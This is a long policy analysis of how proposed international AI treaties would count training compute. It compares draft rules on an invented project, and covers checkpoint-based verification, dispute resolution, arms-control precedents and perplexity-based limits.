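Saved checkpoints provide the strongest evidence that the log is accurate. Suppose a developer keeps several hundred of them, along with the code and the exact order of the data. After the run, the inspector picks some intervals between checkpoints at random. For each interval, the inspector loads the first checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps on trusted chips and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If they match, the declared computation produces the declared result. The match will rarely be exact, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order and round differently. The two sides therefore have to agree on a tolerance beforehand.

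Repeating 1 per cent of a run at the cap takes 10^22 FLOP, about a week's work for 16 H100s. How much this reveals depends on how widespread an error is. If a share f of the intervals does not match the records and the inspector tests n of them, the chance of missing every bad one is

(1 − f)^n

With 30 tests, the inspector would miss an error affecting 10 per cent of the run about 4 per cent of the time, and an error affecting 1 per cent of it about 74 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a systematic mistake, such as a wrong number of tokens per step, but would probably miss an error confined to a single day.

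Reinforcement learning needs a variation on this method. The model's output is partly random, so the inspector can't expect to generate the same rollouts again. The inspector could instead run saved rollouts through the recorded version of the model and check that it would plausibly have generated them. For a system like Beam, where several versions of the model may each generate part of one rollout, the developer would have to record which version generated which part. It would also have to save discarded rollouts.

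The idea of building such checks into the chips dates back to at least 2023, when Yonadav Shavit proposed it. As Erben and colleagues describe his proposal, the chips would log their own activity, regulators would regularly inspect the logs, and a monitoring system would track chips through the supply chain so that inspectors could find them. Erben and colleagues thought this could be very effective, but wrote in 2025 that the technology was not yet available and would need cooperation from chipmakers, cloud companies and governments.

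### Training or inference?

To show that nothing is missing from the total, an inspector has to account for the rest of the chips' time, most of which may be spent on inference. Conventional pretraining is fairly easy to recognise. Erben and colleagues describe its signature as tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network, working for one customer over a long period. Inference can run on smaller groups of chips in many places.

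They had the EU's threshold in mind, though. A run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 390 H100s for a month at half their 8-bit peak speed, so size alone would not reveal it. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to recognize, since chips that generate rollouts are doing inference. Their work is part of training because of where the output goes, which a meter on the chip can't measure.

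Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record where the output goes. Their plan is meant to verify what share of its computing power a company spends on making AI more capable, so that the company could credibly promise to reduce that share. That purpose differs from a compute cap's, but the records would be close to what a treaty inspector would want. Each company would keep a database of everything its chips do, measured in GPU-hours. An entry for a research job would include the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and datasets, and links to any further jobs it started. An entry for inference would include the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. The summary would also describe a random sample of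 around 30 projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities.

Dean and Larsen do not consider this basic version strong enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total chip time, a company with 100,000 H100s could have about 2 million chip-hours unaccounted for over two weeks. At half the 16-bit peak speed, that is enough for 3.6×10^24 FLOP, more than three times MIRI's cap. An audit could therefore be accurate about the company as a whole and still be unable to rule out a prohibited run. To enforce a low cap, inspectors would have to examine individual jobs as well as the company's totals.

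Closer inspection risks exposing code, data and checkpoints, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Under MIRI's draft, the inspectors would include people from the rival power. Hardware records are less sensitive, but inspectors can learn less from them. Narrow counting rules ease this trade-off because they require less information.

### From a pretraining run to a teacher's history

Some of the items that drafters want to count could be checked much more easily than others. The ranking below, from easiest to hardest, is a judgement based on the evidence above.

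| Item | What an inspector could use | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| One declared pretraining run | Code, data, checkpoints and chip logs | A few per cent, mainly from attention and recomputation |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | The same records for each run | Whether the list of runs is complete |
| Reinforcement learning | Rollouts, model versions, and logs from generators and judges | Discarded rollouts and work by outside services |
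| Synthetic data the developer made | Inference logs and saved output | Which model each batch was for |
| Failed runs and experiments | Logs of all the developer's chip time | How to divide shared research between projects |
| Another company's base model | The parameters and that company's declaration | The number of training tokens |
| Data from outside | The seller's records, if any | Rejected samples and unlabelled machine-written text |
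| A teacher model's full history | Records from every earlier developer | Almost everything, if one of them kept no records or refuses access |

The first five items can be checked at one company, using records that a treaty could require it to keep. Failed experiments therefore rank above another company's base model, even though drafters are more inclined to leave the experiments out. The compute used for failed experiments is in the developer's own logs, and the disagreement is over how to assign it.

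The last three depend on other companies, which may be outside the treaty and often did the work before it existed. If a teacher model was available only through an online service, the only evidence may be the text it produced. The inspector then has to rely on public estimates of the model's training compute, which are off by a factor of 3 to 30.

Adding an uncertain item to a precise one gives an uncertain total. Suppose inspectors have confirmed that a student model's own training took 2×10^23 FLOP, give or take 5 per cent. The best public estimate for its teacher is 3×10^24, accurate to within a factor of 3. Under a causal-history count, the student's total is between 1.2×10^24 and 9.2×10^24, and measuring the student's training more carefully would not narrow that range.

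## What total does each rule give for the same model?

The rules are easiest to compare when applied to the same model. The project below is invented, with figures near a cap of 10^24 FLOP, where the choice of rule matters most.

A developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters, all of them active for every token. It pretrains the model on 6 trillion tokens, one trillion of which a teacher model with 100 billion parameters generated. It then continues training on more specialised text and finishes with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates 2 trillion tokens of rollouts and the updates use a quarter of them. Before the main run, the developer trained 60 small models from scratch to compare settings. Its researchers read the results and discarded all 60 models.

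| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 6 trillion tokens | 6 × (20×10^9) × (6×10^12) | 7.2×10^23 |
| Continued training on 0.5 trillion tokens | 6 × (20×10^9) × (0.5×10^12) | 6×10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning updates on 0.5 trillion tokens | 6 × (20×10^9) × (0.5×10^12) | 6×10^22 |
| Rollouts of 2 trillion tokens | 2 × (20×10^9) × (2×10^12) | 8×10^22 |
| Synthetic data, 1 trillion tokens from the teacher | 2 × (100×10^9) × (1×10^12) | 2×10^23 |
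| The teacher's own training on 5 trillion tokens | 6 × (100×10^9) × (5×10^12) | 3×10^24 |
| Discarded experiments | 60 × (5×10^21) | 3×10^23 |

The calculations leave out the compute for attention, and a program scores the rollouts using almost no compute. All the arithmetic is done on 16-bit numbers, and most of the rules count each 16-bit operation as one operation. The teacher is an open model that another company published well before the treaty. The developer generated the synthetic text itself and keeps it private. People wrote everything else that the two models learned from.

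### The totals

The table applies a cap of 10^24 FLOP to every rule, whatever limit its drafters chose. It also keeps the lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for post-training in the two per-run drafts. The last column lists interpretations that go beyond the drafters' wording.

| Rule | Total (FLOP) | Verdict | Reading behind the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues; If Anyone Builds It: pretraining run | 7.2×10^23 | Lawful | Generating data is not part of the run |
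| The same drafts: reinforcement learning without rollouts | 6×10^22 | Lawful | Rollouts are inference |
| The same drafts: reinforcement learning with rollouts | 1.4×10^23 | Prohibited | Rollouts are part of the run |
| California's SB 53 | 8.4×10^23 or 9.2×10^23 | Under | Generating data does not count; rollouts may |
| European Commission, cumulative count | 1.12×10^24 | Over | Rollouts count; the teacher is a parent model in distillation |
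| Casper and colleagues | 1.42×10^24 | Over | The teacher counts as an open resource |
| Keep the Future Human | 4.12×10^24 | Over | The researchers' choice to discard the experiments was human judgement |
| Miotti | No single total | Depends on the reading | Almost every item |

**MIRI's draft** allows the pretraining run, even if a state insisted on counting the synthetic data, which would bring the run to 9.2×10^23 FLOP. The continued training, at 6×10^22, is below the lower cap. Both runs need the inspectors' approval because they are above 10^22. The 60 trial models, at 5×10^21 each, need no approval unless inspectors treat them as a single search of 3×10^23 FLOP, which would need approval but still be under the main cap.

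The reinforcement learning run is the difficult one. The updates alone take 6×10^22 FLOP, and the rollouts bring the total to

6×10^22 + 8×10^22 = 1.4×10^23 FLOP

This is 40 per cent over the lower cap. Under Article II of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, development above the cap that the technical body has not authorised "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A state could therefore face that presumption because it honestly classified rollouts as inference.

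The run is prohibited only if rollouts count and the lower cap applies to new models. If the lower cap covers only older models, as a note on Article IV suggests, the main cap applies to the run, which is then lawful with or without rollouts. The articles better support the two stricter readings, so the run is probably prohibited.

The developer could avoid the breach by halving the number of rollouts, which would bring the run to exactly 10^23 FLOP, which the draft allows. The developer could also keep all the rollouts and split the work into two runs of 7×10^22 FLOP each, which would comply but use the same total compute.

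**The European Commission's** cumulative count adds everything except the teacher's training and the discarded experiments:

(7.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 2.0) × 10^23 = 1.12×10^24 FLOP

This verdict depends on counting the synthetic data, without which the total would fall to 9.2×10^23. Leaving out the rollouts would not change it, because the total would still be 1.04×10^24. The teacher's training is not counted because the Commission excludes parent models used in distillation. A state could object that a model is not distilled if only a sixth of its pretraining text came from a teacher. If that objection succeeded, the teacher's training could count under the general rule on compute that contributes to capabilities, and the total would rise to 4.12×10^24.

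The guidelines' narrower definition, which applies to models outside the systemic-risk class, gives 8.4×10^23 FLOP, or 9.2×10^23 if rollouts contribute directly to parameter updates. SB 53 gives the same two figures because its list leaves out data generation. If a treaty used the Commission's term "training compute" without specifying which definition applies, two states could calculate different totals for the same model, one within the limit and one over it.

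Neither total would lead to a ban in the EU. The cumulative total is about a ninth of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and passing that threshold only adds duties. This model would normally have the standard duties of a general-purpose model, because it generates text and used more than 10^23 FLOP.

**Aguirre's causal-history count** in Keep the Future Human adds the teacher's training to the cumulative total:

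1.12×10^24 + 3×10^24 = 4.12×10^24 FLOP

Nearly three-quarters of this total comes from a model that another company trained. The project is "over" only because of the common cap. It uses 0.4 per cent of Aguirre's own limit of 10^27, and is also below the 10^25 at which US companies would have to register a run. If software rather than researchers had selected the settings, the experiments would count too and the total would be 4.42×10^24. Dalrymple's weighted count would cover at least the same items.

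**The project count** from Casper and colleagues includes the experiments but leaves out the open teacher:

1.12×10^24 + 3×10^23 = 1.42×10^24 FLOP

If the teacher's parameters were unpublished, this count would be 4.42×10^24, the largest of all. Publishing them therefore changes the total by a factor of three, although the student is the same in both cases. This verdict also results from the common cap.

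**Miotti's treaty** limits the compute "required to develop" a system, and almost any of the totals above could fit those words. As an example of an emergency response, Miotti describes stopping a training run just before or after it crosses the threshold, which suggests that states would monitor individual runs. This supports a narrow count, under which the pretraining run would be lawful. However, the treaty's broad definition of compute supports a wider count.

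The unit makes the totals more uncertain, because Miotti counts 32-bit operations and this project used none. Converting by the number of bits would halve every figure, lowering the cumulative total from 1.12×10^24 to 5.6×10^23, which is within the limit.

However, the project would probably breach Miotti's treaty whatever its own total. The treaty prohibits the use of any system above the cap, and the teacher took 3×10^24 FLOP to train, or 1.5×10^24 after conversion, so the developer could not lawfully use the teacher to generate the synthetic data. The project would avoid this breach only if the unit were read literally, which would give the teacher a total of zero as well.

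### Changing one assumption at a time

Each column of the next table changes one fact about the project and keeps the rest the same. The rows for MIRI's draft show the post-training run, which is subject to the lower cap.

| Count | Original project | Synthetic data already public | Continued training and reinforcement learning form one run | Figure off by up to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, without rollouts | 6×10^22: lawful | No change | 1.2×10^23: prohibited | 4.2×10^22 to 7.8×10^22: lawful |
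| Scher and colleagues, with rollouts | 1.4×10^23: prohibited | No change | 2×10^23: prohibited | 9.8×10^22 to 1.82×10^23: uncertain |
| European Commission, cumulative | 1.12×10^24: over | 9.2×10^23: under | No change | 7.8×10^23 to 1.46×10^24: uncertain |
| Casper and colleagues | 1.42×10^24: over | 1.22×10^24: over | No change | 9.94×10^23 to 1.85×10^24: uncertain |
| Keep the Future Human | 4.12×10^24: over | No change | No change | 2.9×10^24 to 5.4×10^24: over |

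**Public synthetic data.** In this version, the teacher's owner had already generated the same trillion tokens and posted them online, and the developer downloaded them. The Commission's total falls by 2×10^23 FLOP, which brings it below the cap. Casper and colleagues would also leave out the compute used to generate open data, but they count the discarded experiments, which keep their total above the cap. Aguirre's total stays the same because that rule traces compute through the text to the teacher, regardless of who published the text. The student trains on the same text as before, so it should be just as capable.

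If a developer alternated between specialised text and reinforcement learning within a single program, it would be natural to call the two stages one run. Under MIRI's draft, the reinforcement learning updates and the continued training would then total 1.2×10^23 FLOP, and the run would be prohibited even without counting rollouts. The other counts already add up the model's stages, so their totals would not change.

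An official who relied on MIRI's shorter summary could reach the same result even if the two stages were months apart, because the summary's wording on post-training does not mention runs.

Combining more stages into one run can make the draft less strict. If pretraining, continued training and reinforcement learning all formed one run, the total would be 9.2×10^23 FLOP including the rollouts. That run would face only the main cap and would be lawful. With rollouts left out, the same training is lawful if counted as three runs, prohibited as two and lawful as one. Counting this project as one run is hard to defend, because the draft treats training after pretraining as a separate run. It would be more plausible for a developer who mixed reinforcement learning into the training from the first week.

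The last column applies the Commission's 30 per cent margin of error to every rule. The pretraining run stays under the limit, since even 30 per cent more would bring it to only 9.4×10^23 FLOP. Three of the five verdicts in the table become uncertain. The project count is one of them, but only narrowly, because the lower end of its range is 9.94×10^23 FLOP, just under the limit.

The developer would need to measure more accurately to settle these cases. The Commission's cumulative total is 12 per cent above the cap, so the model is still over the cap if the declared figure is no more than about 10 per cent too high. The result for the reinforcement learning run with rollouts holds for an error of up to 28 per cent. Logs of tokens and model sizes should be accurate enough for both.

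The causal-history count gives the most certain result, although it includes the item that is hardest to measure, the teacher's training compute. The rest of the project adds up to 1.12×10^24 FLOP, which is already over the cap. If the only figure for the teacher were a public estimate accurate to within a factor of 3, its training could have taken anything from 10^24 to 9×10^24 FLOP, and the student's total would lie between 2.1×10^24 and 1.01×10^25 FLOP.

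### Other caps and other projects

The rules give different verdicts on this project because some of its totals are below 10^24 FLOP and others are above it. If every item were a fifth as large, even Aguirre's total would be below the limit, at 8.2×10^23 FLOP, and every rule with a definite total would allow the project. If every item were 1.4 times as large, pretraining alone would take 1.01×10^24 FLOP, and all of those rules would prohibit it. Between those sizes, the verdict can depend on the counting rule.

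A different cap would change that range. Koopmanschap and Barten find that four of the eight proposals they compare set a strict limit on training compute: one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. At 10^25, which Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed in 2025, every declared total for the invented project is lawful. But the teacher's figure would start to matter, because the top of its range brings the causal-history total to 1.01×10^25, just over the limit.

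## Who would settle a dispute over the count, and how could the rule be changed?

The invented project's reinforcement learning run takes 6×10^22 FLOP without rollouts and 1.4×10^23 with them, and MIRI's lower cap lies between those figures. Someone has to decide what the treaty's words mean, because the two states may agree completely on what the chips did, and better measurement cannot settle their dispute.

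Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, the inspectors at the training site would be the first to deal with a disputed count. An American and a Chinese inspector must each approve the run, and either can refuse or ask for changes. The draft sets no deadline and no rule for resolving an unclear count, so the stricter inspector's reading applies. If the Chinese inspector counts rollouts and the American does not, an American company has to generate fewer rollouts or not train at all.

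This works only for runs the inspectors know about. Suppose a state plans a run whose updates take 9×10^21 FLOP, and it leaves out the rollouts because it considers them inference. Its total is below the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so the state doesn't report the run. If the updates use a quarter of the generated tokens, a rival that includes the rollouts gets 2.1×10^22 FLOP and concludes that the state should have reported the run.

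The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* relies more on its international agency. The agency can extend its 30-day review as often as it likes, though a state can appeal against excessive delay. It shares information about declared training runs only if it finds a violation, so rival states would rarely know enough to challenge a count, and the agency's interpretation would usually stand. MIRI's later agreement instead gives the United States and China everything the technical body receives.

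### A dispute after training

Article XI of MIRI's agreement lets any state raise a concern about another's compliance, including an ambiguous situation. The other state has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, gives states ten days to explain.

If the explanation does not satisfy the first state, that state can go to the Executive Council. The Council can ask the technical body to collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violating state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which range up to sabotage and military strikes on data centres.

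The Council's first members are the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus. It could rule on a dispute between two other countries, but if one member accused the other, the accused state would take part in the decision and could block it. The accused state could also block a challenge inspection, which needs consensus too. Article XI provides no arbitrator or court to break the deadlock.

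A deadlock could still have consequences, because Article XII allows a single state to take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" of a violation aimed at superintelligence. The draft presumes that unauthorised training above the cap has this aim, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. Scher and colleagues describe force as a last resort and chose short deadlines so that states would wait for a ruling, but short deadlines don't help if a deadlock prevents one. A disagreement over 8×10^22 FLOP of rollouts could therefore fall under the same article as a secret superintelligence project, although both governments would have strong reasons to stop well short of invoking it.

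Under Miotti's treaty, states are to consult each other and settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. The treaty refers to Article 33 of the UN Charter, which lists mediation, arbitration and courts among the options. It sets no deadline and names no one to decide the dispute if talks fail. A state that benefits from an unclear definition could decline arbitration.

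### Who can change the rule

In MIRI's agreement, the technical body can change specific definitions, but either Council member can veto a change. "Fundamental revisions" need an amendment, which takes effect for every party once the Council agrees. Other states can recommend amendments but do not vote on them.

A new counting rule could be a change the technical body can make itself or one that requires an amendment. Adding the words "including rollouts" to the definition of a training run looks like a clarification. Changing the cap from a limit on each run to a limit on each model's total would prohibit a lot of training that had been lawful, so a state could insist on an amendment. Either Council member can block both kinds of change, but a change by the technical body arguably stands unless one of them vetoes it, while an amendment fails unless both support it.

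The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can also change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. This power does not extend to definitions, so if developers began splitting large runs into small ones, the Director-General could lower the threshold for everyone but could not redefine a run. An inspector's refusal is stronger because it requires nobody's agreement and never lapses.

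Under Miotti's treaty, states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, but the method of decision, vote or consensus, is not specified. A future international agency would take over adjusting the threshold. The treaty describes its threshold definitions as imperfect, and states are expected to update them. Those updates could change the counting rule as well as the number.

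Scher and colleagues leave several matters to future annexes, including the exact definition of an AI chip, the monitoring of training runs and the certified destruction of old chips. They do not mention an annex on counting FLOP. They also suggest that some details might stay out of the agreement, as with nuclear safeguards, which each country negotiates with the International Atomic Energy Agency. That would be a poor model for a counting rule, because two countries could get different totals for the same training.

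### How arms control dealt with uncertain numbers

The 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 led to years of argument between the United States and the Soviet Union. American scientists could not measure a Soviet explosion directly, so they recorded its seismic waves and converted the magnitude m into a yield Y with a formula of this kind:

m = a + b · log₁₀(Y)

The values of a and b depend on the rock. The Americans knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the waves' energy than at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. An explosion of the same size therefore produced a larger signal in Kazakhstan. If b is 0.75 and scientists set a too low by 0.3, they overestimate the yield by a factor of

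10^(0.3/0.75) ≈ 2.5

A lawful test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 375. In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the conversion from seismic readings to yield was at fault. The two sides could agree on the seismic record and still disagree about the yield. Even with a correction for the rock, estimates were usually uncertain by a factor of about 2, so a test estimated at 150 kilotons could have been anywhere from 75 to 300.

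In 1988 the two countries ran a joint experiment in which each set off a nuclear device at its own test site while the other's scientists took measurements there. One method used a cable in a hole close to the device. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened gave the yield to within about 30 per cent. A protocol signed in 1990 gave each side the right to make such measurements at the other's larger tests, and the treaty finally entered into force that December.

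The two governments had also reached an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but that either side could ask for consultations about them.

The treaties on long-range nuclear weapons replaced some measurements with agreed numbers. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads. Satellites could not see the warheads inside a missile or a bomber, so the treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles generally counted as ten warheads, and a bomber not equipped for them counted as one.

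Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors checked the actual number of warheads on selected missiles. But each bomber counted as one warhead, even though a B-52 could carry up to 20 cruise missiles. Both governments knew that figure was wrong, but they got the same total from the same list of aircraft.

### A formula, a fixed charge or a margin

An agreed formula would work for most of a developer's own training. The treaty could count 6 operations per active parameter for each token used in an update and 2 for each token a model generates or reads, plus a term for attention. It would also have to specify whether to count recomputation and discarded output. Two states with the same logs would then get the same total.

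A formula fitted to one design could give wrong results for another, as the Nevada formula did in Kazakhstan. Models that reuse their layers or process only selected parts of earlier text already cause this problem. The two states could copy the 1988 experiment. Each would train a small model of the new design while the other's experts counted the operations, and the two states would then adjust the formula. At 10^22 FLOP, such a test would be small enough to repeat for every important new design.

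A fixed multiplier would work less well for reinforcement learning. Suppose the treaty counted every such run as four times the compute of its updates, however many tokens the run generated. That would be about right for a developer who trained on a tenth of the generated tokens. The count would be three times the true figure for a developer who trained on all of them, and about an eighth of the true figure for one who trained on the best of 100 attempts. Since developers can log their tokens, there is little reason to accept such errors.

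Fixed charges make more sense when the records do not exist. Suppose a student model took 2×10^23 FLOP and nobody can establish its teacher's training compute. If the treaty charged 10^23 for any outside teacher, both states would calculate 3×10^23. The charge would be a poor measure of how much the student had learned, and developers would pick the strongest teacher they could find, since a weak one would add just as much to the count. Higher charges for larger teachers would reduce that incentive. START I similarly had different rules for different bombers.

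A margin below the limit allows for measurement errors but not for differences in definition. Counting rollouts more than doubles the total for the invented run, which no reasonable margin could absorb. An understanding on slight breaches, like the one in the 1974 treaty, would still be a useful addition. MIRI chose a cap below the level at which it expects danger, so a run that exceeds the cap by 3 per cent because of a counting error is probably no more dangerous than a lawful one. The states could discuss such a run without presuming that anyone was trying to build superintelligence.

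Developers will also find uses of compute that no formula anticipates. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, discuss the related problem of defining the work that AI companies would have to limit if they agreed to slow down. They want a definition that experts who disagree about how much a given activity improves AI would still apply in the same way, and that holds up when companies relabel their work. In doubtful cases they prefer to count too much, and they ignore activities that use very little compute.

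MIRI's rule on precision, which takes the higher of two counts, follows the same approach. Applied generally, this approach would settle many arguments quickly, but it is safer before training than afterwards. If inspectors include a doubtful item in advance, the developer can shrink the run, whereas including it a year later would put a state that acted in good faith in breach.

### How often would the cap have to change?

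Even if everyone agreed on the count, a fixed cap would allow more capable models as algorithms improved. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites, a cap meant to hold capability constant would have to fall by two-thirds every year. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, it would be 3.3×10^23 after one year, 3.7×10^22 after three, and 10^22 after a little over four. MIRI's draft lets anyone train below that last level without reporting.

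Under MIRI's agreement, a review conference takes place every three years. If the cap stayed the same until the first one, a model trained at the limit would by then be as capable as one trained with 27 times as much compute at the start. With Miotti's yearly meetings, the factor would be three. Over 16 years, which is how long the test ban treaty took to enter into force, it would be about 43 million, although nobody expects the trend to continue that long.

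Scher and colleagues hope to slow this by restricting research into algorithms. The technical body they propose can also test models trained under the cap to see whether the thresholds are still low enough, and the thresholds can change between conferences.

The need for consensus is a bigger obstacle. Scher and colleagues present it as a protection, because one state cannot relax the limits alone. But one state can also block a reduction, and an unchanged cap becomes looser every month while algorithms are improving. A treaty could instead lower the cap on a fixed schedule unless both states agreed to stop.

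Choosing the schedule would be difficult because the rate of improvement is uncertain and much of the evidence is secret. METR, an independent evaluator, examined progress at Anthropic using internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. A treaty body would need this kind of evidence to set the cap, but sharing it with rival states could spread the methods that make the cap outdated.

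Changing the counting rule could also leave developers without the records they need to recount older models. If a treaty began counting rollouts in its third year, a developer who had kept only logs of the training updates could not recalculate the totals for earlier models. The states would have to either exempt those models or require developers in advance to keep more detailed records than the current rule needs.

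### Would perplexity be easier to agree on?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed limits on how well a model predicts text, which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, and publishes OpenAI's own measurements. A week later, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up. These proposals are for AI companies, but states could adopt the same measure.

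A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Log-perplexity is the prediction error, or loss, that training reduces. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty about each token is, on average, the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural.

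A perplexity limit would suit a treaty because inspectors would measure the model itself. They would not need to know the precision of the arithmetic, how many samples the developer discarded, or how much compute went into a teacher model. Better pretraining algorithms would not make the limit outdated in the way they would a compute limit, because they lower perplexity too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a similar point from a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Developers also track the loss throughout pretraining, so they could stop a run when it reached the limit.

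However, the two states would have to agree on a unit again. Companies cut text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. One cuts the text into 1,300 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 0.77. The other cuts it into 1,600, so its log-perplexity is 0.63, and it appears to have passed a limit of 0.70 that the first has not reached.

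Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove that difference. The states would still have to choose a test text, and its balance of English and Chinese could favour one country's models. The text would also have to stay secret, since a model is unusually good at predicting text it has trained on.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit, because it doesn't capture much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Under a treaty, a developer might exclude from pretraining the kinds of text it expected in the test, then add them afterwards.

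The larger objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differed little in pretraining, though they were released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level could have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between those two models.

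Inspectors would also have to know when to take the measurement. Reinforcement learning can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a finished model may have a higher perplexity than its base model. If a developer mixes reinforcement learning into pretraining, there may be no separate base model to test. The treaty would then need to define where pretraining ends, as MIRI's two compute caps already require.

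Pachocki suggests combining perplexity with other measurements. A treaty could, for example, limit perplexity for pretraining and cap compute for everything after it, but the two states would still have to decide whether rollouts count toward the cap.
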